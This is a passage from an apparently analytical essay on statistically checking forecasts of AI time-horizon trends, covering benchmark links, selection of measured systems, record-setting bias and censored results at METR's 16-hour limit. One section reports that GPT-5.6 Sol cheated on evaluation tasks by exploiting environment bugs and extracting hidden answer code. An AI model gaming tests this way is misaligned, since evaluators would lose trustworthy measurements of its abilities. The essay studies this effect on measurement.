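Testing more of the old systems on the new version gives a better link. But METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 systems with horizons on the old suite, partly because some were no longer available and others needed different software. METR says that evaluating a system typically takes at least one to two weeks, so testing the 17 more needed to reach Costa's 31 would take at least four to eight months if done one at a time. Fewer systems are needed if they are further apart in ability. Doubling the spread of their horizons reduces the number to a quarter.

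*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divided benchmarks into smaller sets of questions and put the sets on one scale using the systems that had answered them all, which numbered between 3,467 and 4,680 for each benchmark. Testing that many systems is affordable with multiple-choice questions, but not with tasks that take an AI agent many steps.

Unchanged tasks can also serve as a link. METR's January revision left 102 tasks unchanged and gave another 13 only a new estimate of human time. Some of these tasks may become easier for later systems for reasons unrelated to general ability, such as their solutions leaking into training data. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a filter that places the shared items on one scale, removes the 10% that fit the link worst, and repeats this up to five times. The filter can remove a few leaked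 tasks, but if most of the shared tasks have leaked, the link will shift and the tasks that haven't leaked may look like outliers.

Resampling whole task families needs no new evaluations. With 80 families, each family is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so the range of results shows how much the horizon depends on each one. METR resamples separately for each system to produce its published intervals, but a check on a trend should use the same resampled families for all systems in a round, so that shared errors can cancel. The drawback is a wider interval and a lower chance of detecting a real change of pace.

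Reweighting can stop large task families from dominating. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single tasks. Removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%. An analyst could also use weights to match the mix of tasks in real work, but would have to justify that mix and could lose much of the precision. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks are optimisation problems and the analyst wants them to count for 40% of the result. If all the tasks are equally noisy, the reweighted average is only as precise as one from 50 equally weighted tasks.

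Evaluators don't need a link if they keep one version of the benchmark frozen. They can continue to improve the suite, but they also run each new system on the old version and use those results for the check. This makes every evaluation more expensive and preserves known errors, such as the wrong answers in the first version of FrontierMath. It works only while the old version still has tasks that the newest systems fail.

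## How the selection of systems distorts a check

The fitted trend and the later results both come from systems that evaluators or developers chose to measure. If they change how they choose, or choose partly by score, later results can fall above or below the forecast even though the pace of AI progress has not changed.

### How a system gets a time horizon

Developers decide which systems to release and which outsiders may test them. METR also needs working access to a system. For an open-weight system, whose parameters anyone can download, it must find a host that runs the system correctly and keeps no data, because most of METR's tasks are private. METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a system out of curiosity. It publishes a horizon once the system is public and METR has an estimate it is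 confident in.

METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable systems. It names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent systems that lack a horizon.

Expected strength also affects which systems are measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) did not re-estimate some systems on the enlarged suite because they had been so far behind the leaders at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. Of the 14 systems it re-estimated, 11 were state-of-the-art, compared with 17 of the 33 that had horizons on the old suite.

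### Recorded facts and unrecorded scores

Let $y$ be a system's horizon and $x$ the facts the forecast uses, such as the release date. Let $S=1$ mean that the horizon enters the record. The horizons in the record then follow the distribution

$$p(y \mid x, S=1) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(S=1 \mid x, y)}{P(S=1 \mid x)}$$

The forecast gives $p(y \mid x)$. If a system's chance of entering the record depends only on $x$, the fraction equals 1 and the predictive distribution stays valid. For example, an evaluator could test only systems released in spring without distorting a forecast based on release dates.

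If the chance that a system enters the record also depends on $y$, the predictive distribution is wrong for the recorded systems. Suppose evaluators published only horizons above the central forecast. All the PIT values would be above one half, but 95% of the published results would fall inside the 95% prediction interval, because dropping the lower half removes half of the results inside the interval and half of those outside it. An analyst who checked only coverage would miss the problem.

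Whether selecting systems by expected strength distorts the check depends on what the forecaster includes in $x$. Suppose evaluators test only systems whose public benchmark scores are above the trend, and these scores correlate at 0.8 with the systems' deviations from the horizon trend. If systems scatter around the horizon trend by 0.5 doublings, the tested ones will have horizons about 1.25 times the trend. The forecast can correct for this if $x$ includes the public scores, but not if it includes only release dates.

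Statisticians call the harmless case data missing at random, which means the chance that a result is missing depends only on what the record contains. According to *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness*, an analyst can then fit the statistical model without describing the selection, provided that the selection rule and the trend have separate parameters. An evaluator can therefore choose the next system by looking at published horizons. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) urges analysts to distinguish conclusions drawn from the likelihood of one data set from claims about repeated samples. A simulated check makes claims about repeated samples, so if the choice of later systems depends on earlier results, the simulation should apply the selection rule again in each round.

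Selecting systems by score distorts a trend less when the selection rule stays the same. If every recorded horizon is on average 1.25 times too high for its date, the fitted line and the later results are too high by the same factor, and the slope is still right. If the rule changes between the fit and the check, a gap appears between the line and the later results even if the underlying trend hasn't changed.

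### Trends built from record-setters

Many AI trends include only the best systems of their time. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* plots the highest horizon reached so far among 26 evaluated systems, and Ho and colleagues fitted their ability trend only to systems that were state of the art at release. This is reasonable for a forecaster who cares about the most capable system available, but the highest result depends on how many systems are considered.

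Suppose systems scatter around a trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The best of 5 lies on average 0.58 doublings above the trend, a factor of 1.5, and the best of 20 lies 0.93 doublings above it, a factor of 1.9. If the number of systems released per quarter grows from 5 to 20 within a year, the best horizon rises by an extra 0.35 doublings. A true doubling time of six months would look like 5.1 months over that year, even though the typical system improved no faster.

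Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, studied the general problem, with temperature records and biological evolution in mind. They add a steady drift $c$ per entry to independent random values:

$$X_n = Y_n + cn$$

Without drift, the $n$th entry has a $1/n$ chance of setting a record. Twenty equally capable systems would therefore set about 3.6 records on average, and a chart of records would rise even if AI had not improved.

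With drift, Franke and colleagues give an exact answer for the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer upper tail. If $g$ is the scale of the distribution, the long-run share of entries that set a record is

$$p = 1 - e^{-c/g}$$

The same equations imply that the current record is on average $g \ln(1/p)$ above the trend. If the trend doubles every six months with a scatter of 0.5 doublings, $g$ is 0.39. With one new system every three months, 72% of systems set a record, and the record is about 1.1 times the trend. With 15 new systems every three months, 8% set a record, and the record is about twice the trend. In both cases, records rise at the true rate as long as the number of new systems every three months stays constant.

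Records also vary less than ordinary systems: the best of 20 has a standard deviation of 0.26 doublings, about half that of a single system. A forecaster who fits a trend to such records and then tests it on ordinary systems will predict horizons that are too long and intervals that are too narrow. Even if the trend were known exactly, only about 20% of ordinary systems would fall inside a 95% interval for the best of 20.

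Testing a forecast only on record-setting systems can hide a slowdown. Pimpale and colleagues scored their full forecasts only on frontier systems and ignored any test period that had none. If no system had set a record for several months, those months would have added no error, even though the forecast predicted progress. They do not report how often this happened. Counting the previous record as the result for an empty period would avoid the problem.

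### Simulating the whole field

The remedy is to simulate every system that could have entered the record, including those nobody measured, and then select from them in the same way the real systems were selected.

1. List the systems released in the fitted and held-out periods. If the number is uncertain, draw it from a plausible range in each round.
2. Draw one trend and give every system a true horizon around it.
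3. Apply the evaluators' rule for choosing which systems to test, using simulated public scores if the rule depends on them.
4. Simulate the tests, with the usual errors shared between systems.
5. Keep only the results that would have entered the record, such as those that beat every earlier result.
6. Calculate the test statistic from these results and compare it with the value from the real record.

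If the original forecast used a line fitted to record results, each round of the simulation must also select the record results from the simulated early systems and fit the line to those.

The order of the last steps matters because evaluators select on measured horizons, which include measurement error. Suppose true horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, and independent measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.3, giving a combined standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of 20 measured horizons is then on average 0.93 doublings above the trend. About 0.34 of that is measurement error, so the record-holder's measured horizon is typically about 1.26 times its true one. A simulation that picked the record-holder first and added the error afterwards would leave out this exaggeration.

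Analysts may not know exactly why METR tested one system and skipped another, but they can simulate several plausible selection rules and see whether the result of the check changes. If the trend fails only when the simulation assumes that METR tested systems at random, METR's choice of systems could explain the failure.

### The best of many private versions

Developers can use scores to choose which systems enter the public record. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million comparisons and 243 systems. They found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

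Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their measured ratings differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice, versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead would be real, but its published rating would still tend to be too high.

Access to the Arena's data can have a similar effect. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a system's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

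These practices matter for Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts of January 2026 scores, which extrapolate Arena ratings and then convert them into benchmark scores. If companies test more private versions or train on more Arena data over time, ratings will rise faster than general ability. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those for private versions. An analyst could then include all the versions in the simulated field.

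### Missing compute data

Some forecasters use training compute instead of release dates because compute is a possible cause of progress. Testing such a forecast requires systems with both a compute estimate and a measured result. Costa looked for such systems among 62 selected ones, 27 closed and 35 open-weight.

| Data available | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and METR horizon | 7 | 0 |
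| Horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |

Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and an evaluation result. Compute estimates are missing for every selected closed system released in 2026, so a forecaster could not fit a compute-based trend to earlier systems and test it on the newest ones. The seven are also clustered in time, and Costa treats a line through them as purely descriptive.

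Costa considers the missing data unlikely to be ignorable, because disclosure depends on the company, the type of access and the date. Adding these factors to the forecast would not be enough, since no 2026 system has both a compute figure and a performance result from which to estimate the relationship. Companies' reasons for withholding compute figures might also be related to performance. If they withheld figures mainly for systems that achieved more with less compute, a trend fitted to the disclosed figures would predict too little progress for the rest.

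Release dates avoid this gap, which is partly why Pimpale and colleagues chose them for their forecasts. But a trend over release dates combines the effects of growth in compute, better algorithms and other changes. If spending on compute slowed while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, extrapolating that trend would not account for the slowdown.

Testing more open-weight systems would help, since their compute estimates already exist. Costa recommends testing a fixed panel of them repeatedly. METR had published horizons for several such systems, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, before it moved to the larger suite. Costa's record uses horizons from the larger suite, so the older results could fill the gap only through a link between the two suites, which has its own uncertainty.

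### Changes in tools and budgets

Evaluators may also have run a held-out system with a different scaffold from the fitted ones, meaning the software that gives a system tools and manages its steps. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most of the earlier systems used the same METR scaffold, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview. METR now tries each new system on a small set of development tasks and chooses a scaffold for it. The scaffold can be a general one or a company's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex.

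Choosing a scaffold for each system gives a better estimate of what it can do, because an unsuitable one can hide its abilities. But if the systems used to fit the trend all had one general scaffold and the later systems had tailored ones, part of any gain comes from the change of scaffold. Improvements in tools belong in a forecast of the best results available at each date, but not in a forecast for a fixed set-up.

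METR's change of evaluation software in January 2026 indicates the rough size of the effect. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 13 times GPT-4o's with the old software and 27 times with the new. The ratio roughly doubled, but these two systems had the largest changes in opposite directions, and some of the difference is chance. On the enlarged suite, three systems had nearly the same results with both versions of the software. The software is therefore unlikely to explain much of METR's faster trend, though it can distort a comparison between two particular systems.

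The inference budget, meaning the computation a system may use while working on a task, can cause a larger problem if it grows steadily. A forecaster could add it to the trend:

$$\log_2 h = a + bx + k \log_2 r + e$$

Here $r$ is the token budget and $k$ measures how strongly the horizon responds to it. Suppose $k$ is 0.3, and both budgets and horizons double every six months. Growing budgets account for 0.6 of the horizon's two doublings a year. If evaluators stop raising the budget, the horizon's doubling time rises to 8.6 months, even though the systems improve as fast as before. Evaluators could not have determined the budget's contribution from the earlier results, because budgets rose steadily over time.

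Evaluators can separate the two by testing the same system with several budgets, which Costa recommends. To check a trend, they can run some later systems with both the earlier and the new scaffold and budget. Earlier set-ups can be hard to recreate, and some old systems can no longer be tested. METR's new trend still includes results for one version of GPT-4 and for o1-preview that METR obtained with the old software before those systems were withdrawn.

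### Choosing the start date after seeing the data

Analysts also select data when they decide where the fit begins. The table shows how much this choice affects METR's January 2026 estimates. The last column gives the horizon extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to the release of Claude Opus 4.6, 346 days later.

| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
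|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 3.6-fold | 3.4 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 6.3 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 hours |

The trend since 2024 comes closest to METR's measurement of about 12 hours. The fit includes systems released up to November 2025, so this is not a successful forecast from early 2025. The 89-day estimate is based on the fewest systems, and METR's table gives no interval for it.

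A better test uses a faster rate that forecasters had already considered in early 2025. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR's original report said the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months, an estimate based on only six systems. From the same starting point, those doubling times give 4.8 to 13.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range that includes the measured result. This supports the faster trend, although METR's headline forecast used the slower one.

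A trend fitted to a short period can look unusually fast by chance. In the eight-system example, the true doubling time is six months and the scatter is 0.5 doublings. A line fitted to the last four systems will give a doubling time of 4.1 months or less about 16% of the time. If the analyst can fit either the last three or the last four systems and report the faster line, the chance of a result that fast is at least 26%.

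An analyst can also choose which benchmarks to check. One who checks six independent benchmarks at the 5% level has a 26% chance of finding at least one false break. The analyst can also choose how to calculate the horizon. In METR's comparison of modelling assumptions, Barry found that most reasonable changes lower the 50% horizons of recent systems and often raise their 80% horizons. Someone who chose the method after seeing the results could therefore make recent progress at the 50% level look slower.

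### Korenblit's breakpoint

An analyst can let the data determine where the trend bends instead of choosing a start date. This removes some discretion, but the significance test must account for the search over dates. *The Asymptotic Distribution for a Single Joinpoint Changepoint Model* (Shi and Lund, 2025) studies this problem for two straight lines that meet at an unknown date. With many observations, the test statistic behaves like the maximum of a random curve over all possible dates, so comparing it with the usual threshold for a date fixed in advance would produce too many false alarms. With few systems, an analyst can simulate straight trends, search each one for its best bend, and count how often the improvement in fit is at least as large as in the real data.

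In Korenblit's bent-line fit to METR's data, the slope on the ability scale rose from 0.41 before the bend in early 2024 to 3.14 after it. The fit allowed for errors in human completion times, and using a larger error for tasks with only estimated times changed the results little, so the bend is less likely to come from treating task lengths as exact.

The size of the change is less certain than the two slopes suggest. METR's table lists two versions of GPT-4, released in March and November 2023, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. A fit that starts with these systems will have an almost flat early slope, while one that includes the rapid rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 will have a steeper one. Korenblit described the result only as a lean towards the bend, and the bent line's 64% weight in the combined forecast is not a 64% probability that the trend bent.

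The date agrees with that of the bend Ho and colleagues found in benchmark scores, but neither analysis tested its bent line on systems released after the fit.

### Old data or recent data

If the pace changed in 2024, older systems could mislead a forecast. Moss argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that there is little reason to go back to 2019, especially given the known kink in the trend, and that getting the latest results matters more. Kwa objected that the early years help rule out curves that fit only recent years.

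A fit to recent systems adapts to a change of pace but has fewer systems to average out chance. Suppose four more systems follow the eight in the example, at months 24 to 33, and the forecaster wants to predict month 42. If the doubling time fell from six months to three after month 21, a line through the last four systems has a typical error of 1.15 doublings, compared with 1.86 for a line through all twelve. If it fell only to five months, the four-system line still has an error of 1.15, but the twelve-system line has an error of 0.72, so the older data improve the forecast despite the change of pace. The two methods are equally good when the new doubling time is about 3.9 months.

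A recent rate of progress may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes much of the speed-up to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from the success or failure of their attempts. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used a small share of their compute, but could not keep doing so once it used a large share. The essay therefore predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but says AI tools could speed up research enough to cause further acceleration.

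A forecaster can compare several start dates at past cutoffs or combine forecasts from several fitting periods. With so few systems, the comparison may not show clearly which start date works best. In that case, publishing the forecasts separately shows readers how much the results depend on the start date.

### Registering a forecast

Forecasters can prevent later adjustments by registering the forecast, which means publishing a dated version before the results exist. Costa calls for a fixed testing plan that uses proper scoring rules or interval coverage, along with a record of the benchmark version, tools and inference budget.

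The registration also needs a rule for which systems count. "The best system of 2027" could mean the highest horizon METR publishes by the end of that year or the highest horizon of any system released that year, including systems METR measures later or never. If the forecast is void whenever METR publishes nothing, selection by score can return, because METR might be unable to give a reliable horizon for the strongest systems. Forecasts of rapid progress would then be cancelled in the cases where they were right.

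Dates need similar precision. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* includes a chart in which seven-month doublings return by the end of 2026, but its text describes a scenario in which they fully return in 2027. If growth slowed in early 2027, the chart would be wrong but the text could still be right.

A forecaster can still register ten doubling times and later publicise only the best one. A public register that scores every forecast would prevent this. The register would not change how developers and evaluators select systems, so the registered plan should also specify the simulated field of systems and the rule for selecting from it.

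## What scores at the limit of a benchmark can still show

A forecast of rapid progress is hardest to test when it comes true, because the strongest systems may be too capable for the benchmark to measure. On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It put the system's 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. An analyst can still test a forecast against such a result, but has to treat it as a lower limit.

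### Censored results, bounded scores and extrapolated horizons

A result is censored when the record shows only that it lies above or below some limit. Suppose a forecast gives the logarithm of a system's horizon a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. An exact result $y$ enters the likelihood as the probability density at $y$, while "at least $L$" enters as the whole probability above $L$:

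$$\text{exact: } \frac{1}{s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y-\mu}{s}\right) \qquad \text{censored: } 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. *Accounting for dropout in xenografted tumour efficacy studies* uses the same pair of terms for animal experiments in which some tumours outgrow a size limit.

The 16-hour limit applies to METR's estimate, which includes measurement error. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so its true horizon could be below 16 hours. If we treat the interval as a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance of this is about one in four. A simulation should therefore add the measurement error before applying the limit.

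A score of 100% sets a lower limit on a system's ability but no upper one, because every sufficiently strong system gets the same score. If a system has a chance $p$ of solving each of 100 equally hard tasks, its chance of a perfect score is $p^{100}$, which is less than 5% when $p$ is below 97%. Near the top, each task also has a larger effect on the estimate of ability. Going from 50 to 51 correct answers raises the estimated log odds of success by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises them by 0.70.

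Faulty tasks can keep the highest possible score below 100%. METR gives the example of a benchmark on which flaws limit every system to 98%, so every system's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. If the analyst knows that 2% of tasks are impossible to pass, the simulation can multiply each chance of success by 0.98.

An extrapolated horizon comes from extending a fitted curve past the longest task. METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so a horizon of 71 hours, for example, depends on the shape of the curve where there are no results. The evidence is in the individual runs, which enter METR's fit through a weighted log-likelihood:

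$$\log \mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\big(S_i \log p_i + (1-S_i)\log(1-p_i)\big)$$

For task $i$, $S_i$ is the share of runs that succeeded, $p_i$ is the success rate the curve gives, and $w_i$ is the task's weight. Very different long horizons can fit the runs almost equally well, and using the runs directly preserves that uncertainty. Entering 71 hours as a measurement with METR's usual factor-of-two error bars would make the result look far more precise than it is.

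### Why success on easy tasks can shorten a horizon

Horizon estimates near the limit of the suite can also depend on results from much shorter tasks. When Barry counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The log-likelihood explains this odd result. Suppose the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on a group of easy tasks and the system achieves 90%. Compared with a perfect prediction, this error lowers the log-likelihood by 0.37 per run. Predicting 50% when the system achieves 60% lowers it by only 0.02. Maximizing the likelihood therefore makes the whole curve shallower, which avoids a few very confident errors on easy tasks but allows substantial errors on long ones.

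Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve can be steeper. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon falls. These figures imply that the old and new curves cross at a task length of five to six hours. The new curve predicts more success on shorter tasks and less on longer ones, even though the system's results on long tasks have not changed. Adding longer tasks to the suite would limit this effect. METR found a substantial reduction in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the system closest to the suite's limit at the time.

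Simulated systems must occasionally fail easy tasks, as real ones do. If they never do, their fitted curves will be too steep and their horizons near the benchmark's limit too short. A real system that exactly follows the trend could then appear to be ahead of it.

### Three ways to score GPT-5.6 Sol

The horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how evaluators scored cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, the system used intermediate submissions with exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public system it had tested with the same general scaffold.

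| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than 13 months of progress even at one doubling every 89 days. Discarding the cheating runs was not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

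A check should use METR's standard rule for both the earlier and the later systems, and show whether the verdict changes under the other rules. The analyst could also treat each cheating run as missing data, because it doesn't show whether the system could have solved the task honestly. Filling in these runs with simulated successes and failures would give a range of horizons. Some of these may fall outside the horizons given by the two extreme rules, because extra successes on short tasks can lower a horizon.

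METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may be sensible for a risk assessment, but an analyst cannot use it as evidence that the trend continued, because METR reached it partly by assuming so.

### What happens when an analyst drops the censored results

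Dropping results at the limit makes progress look too slow, because it removes the strongest systems. In the eight-system example, the forecast for month 30 is centred on 17 hours. If the trend holds, about 55% of simulated results are at or above the 16-hour limit. The rest have a geometric mean of 10.2 hours, so an analyst who used only those would wrongly conclude that results were 40% below the forecast.

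Recording every censored result as exactly 16 hours raises the mean to 13.1 hours, which is still too low. The bias grows as systems improve, so steady improvement would look like a plateau. At month 42, for example, the trend predicts 68 hours, but the recorded result would still be 16.

Researchers who measure drug concentrations have the same problem at the lower limit, since laboratory tests cannot quantify very low values. *Gentamicin Population Pharmacokinetics in Pediatric Patients* explains that discarding values below the limit makes the predicted concentration too high, and that setting them to the limit has a similar effect. Using half the limit is a common compromise, but *Handling data below the limit of quantification in mixed effect models* reports that this also biases the estimates. In simulations for *Confidence interval comparison* (2023), estimates from a censored likelihood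 clearly outperformed those from simple substitution.

### Visual predictive checks in pharmacometrics

Pharmacometrics, the mathematical modelling of how drugs behave in the body, has a standard way to include censored results in a simulated check. In a visual predictive check, the analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted statistical model, plots bands for their percentiles over time, and compares the bands with the percentiles of the real data.

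In *Visual Predictive Checks for Censored and Categorical data*, Bergstrand, Hooker and Karlsson add a second panel that compares the shares of real and simulated results beyond the limit. They also keep the censored results in the data when calculating percentiles. For example, if 30% of results lie above an upper limit, the analyst can still calculate the median, because it depends only on the order of the results. The 90th percentile is unknown because it lies among the censored results.

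Using sets of 1,000 simulations, Bergstrand and colleagues found that both panels together revealed faults in the statistical model more clearly than the measured values alone. Researchers still use the second panel. *Population pharmacokinetics of fosmidomycin and clindamycin in combination with artesunate*, a study of malaria treatment, includes such a panel for each of two drugs. The software that Bergstrand and colleagues describe also accepts upper limits, so the method works with time horizons unchanged.

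Users of a laboratory test usually know its limit in advance, but a forecaster in 2025 could not have planned for METR's 16-hour notice, which METR published on the day it added the first system to reach that level. An analyst checking an old forecast should apply the limit to every simulated and real system, then repeat the check with other plausible limits, such as 12 and 20 hours.

Systems with no measured horizon need separate treatment. The tumour study counts a missing measurement as censored because researchers remove an animal from the experiment when its tumour becomes too large. METR has no such rule for leaving out systems, so an analyst cannot assume that a system without a horizon, such as GPT-5.5, would have reached 16 hours.

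### A censored check for AI systems

The procedure for time horizons has four steps.

1. Simulate complete results for the later systems and estimate their horizons as in an ordinary check, without any limit.
2. Replace every estimate of 16 hours or more with "at least 16 hours".
3. Compare the share of real systems at the limit with the distribution of that share across the simulations.
4. Compare the real and simulated results below the limit, for example by their median or mean error.

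If any systems in the original fit scored at the benchmark's limit, that fit must also use the censored likelihood. Otherwise the simulation starts from a trend that is too slow.

The table applies step 3 to four systems released after the eight in the example. It compares the original trend with one whose doubling time fell from six months to three after month 21, using the same forecast errors for both.

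| Release month | Original forecast | Chance of reaching the limit, original trend | Chance of reaching the limit, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8.5 hours | 10% | 27% |
| 27 | 12 hours | 29% | 79% |
| 30 | 17 hours | 55% | 96% |
| 33 | 24 hours | 76% | 99% |

On average, 1.7 of the four simulated systems reach the limit under the original trend and 3.0 under the faster one. Under the original trend, the month 24 system has a 10% chance of reaching the limit, so the chance that all four do is at most 10%. If all four real systems reached it, that would therefore be evidence against the original trend. The early systems provide most of the evidence. A system reaching the limit at month 27 favours the faster trend by about 2.8 to 1, but one reaching it at month 33 does so by only 1.3 to 1, because by then a system is likely to reach the limit under either trend.

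The analyst cannot simply multiply these ratios, because the four systems' forecast errors are correlated.

### PIT values above the limit

A censored result has no single PIT value, because its position in the predictive distribution is known only to lie above a certain point. Comets, Nguyen and Mentré, in *Dealing with BQL data in normalised prediction distribution errors*, draw one at random from the possible range. They work with a lower limit. For an upper limit $L$, the equivalent is

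$$u = F(L) + v\,\big(1-F(L)\big)$$

where $F(L)$ is the predicted probability of a result below the limit and $v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the example, $F(L)$ is 0.45 at month 30, so a result of "at least 16 hours" gets a PIT value anywhere between 0.45 and 1.

If the forecast is correct, results below the limit fill the range from 0 to 0.45 and the random values fill the rest evenly. Dropping the censored results would leave the upper part of the histogram empty, and setting them to 16 hours would create a spike at 0.45. The analyst should repeat the random draw many times, because about 5% of draws for this ordinary result exceed 0.975, which would make the system look unusually strong.

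In *Prediction discrepancies (pd) for evaluation of models*, Nguyen, Comets and Mentré tested the method on simulated HIV trials, each with 300 measurements of the amount of virus in patients' blood. They compared no limit with limits of 20 and 50 copies per millilitre and ran 1,000 simulated trials for each scenario. With one measurement per patient, the check rejected a correct statistical model about 4% of the time at every limit.

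The check also always detected the error when the later decline in virus levels was, on average, twice as fast as the statistical model assumed. With a limit, it was much worse at detecting an error in how much patients varied. When the rate of that decline varied three times as much between patients as assumed, the detection rate was 100% without a limit, 49% with the lower limit and 34% with the higher one.

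Censoring would cause a similar loss in a check on AI systems. If one company's system had a horizon of 20 hours and another's had 500, both would be recorded as "at least 16 hours", and the difference between them would be lost. The check would also be less likely to detect a wrong average every time, because an AI trend has only a handful of later systems instead of 300 measurements.

Dropping the censored values caused many false alarms. In trials with six measurements per patient, the check rejected a correct statistical model 5% of the time without a limit, 26% with the lower limit and 47% with the higher one, even after allowing for correlation within patients.

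### Seventeen hours or 97

A rival forecast for the month-30 system might be centred on 97 hours, with the same spread in doublings as the original 17-hour forecast. That would require horizons to have doubled about every 2.2 months since month 21. The chance of a horizon of at least 16 hours is 99% under the rival forecast and 55% under the original, so learning only that the horizon is at least 16 hours favours the rival by just 1.8 to 1. An exact measurement of 60 hours would favour it by about 7 to 1.

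The censored result can favor another forecast over the original trend by at most about 1.8 to 1, because the original trend already gave that result a probability of 55%. Even a forecast of 10,000 hours would only raise the probability to almost 100%. The result therefore supports an extreme acceleration about as well as a moderate one.

A measurement of at least 16 hours at month 30 is much better evidence against a halt in progress. If the trend had stopped at its month-21 level of six hours, with the same spread, the chance of a measurement that high would be about 5%. The result favours the original trend over a halt by about 11 to 1.

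Forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview differed by nearly as much as the two in the example. On 7 April 2026, before METR's result, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated about 16 hours from a combined score on other benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* started from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and forecast 87 hours. METR's result of "at least 16 hours" is compatible with both. METR's interval ends at 55 hours, which counts somewhat against the 87-hour forecast, but that upper limit depends on the same few long tasks that led METR to call such measurements unreliable.

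### How common saturation is

Many benchmarks no longer clearly separate the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and rated saturation as high or very high in 29 of them, 14 of which were very high. It defines saturation as the point at which the top systems are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the top systems are indistinguishable but not close to that ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

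Their index compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap:

$$\text{saturation index} = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 0.9 or more as very high. The index uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so it can be high even when all the top systems score poorly. The top scores on the 29 benchmarks are therefore not all close to 100%. A trend check needs to treat scores clustered at 40% differently from scores clustered at 98%, because a benchmark with top scores at 40% can still measure further progress.

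The count of 29 also depends on a choice about sample size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the top systems score 95% and 92% on 1,000 questions. The index is 0.79 (high) when calculated with about 32 questions, the square root of 1,000, but below 0.001 (very low) when calculated with all 1,000. When the researchers used the full number of questions for every benchmark, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about exactly how many are saturated.

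Saturation affected 43% of benchmarks released within the past two years and 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones. The sample included only four private benchmarks, so this is weak evidence that keeping questions private does not help prevent saturation.

Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, partly because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the saturation index for the same gap in scores. Akhtar and colleagues recommend adding questions to improve resolution. This would still help to distinguish 97% from 98%, but comparing systems that can solve every question of the kind the benchmark contains would require harder questions.

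### Longer tasks

METR could raise its benchmark's limit by adding tasks that take people several days or weeks, but five such tasks would give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. If a system always solves half of such tasks and always fails the rest, its measured success rate on a random set of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Using twenty tasks would reduce the standard error to 11 points.

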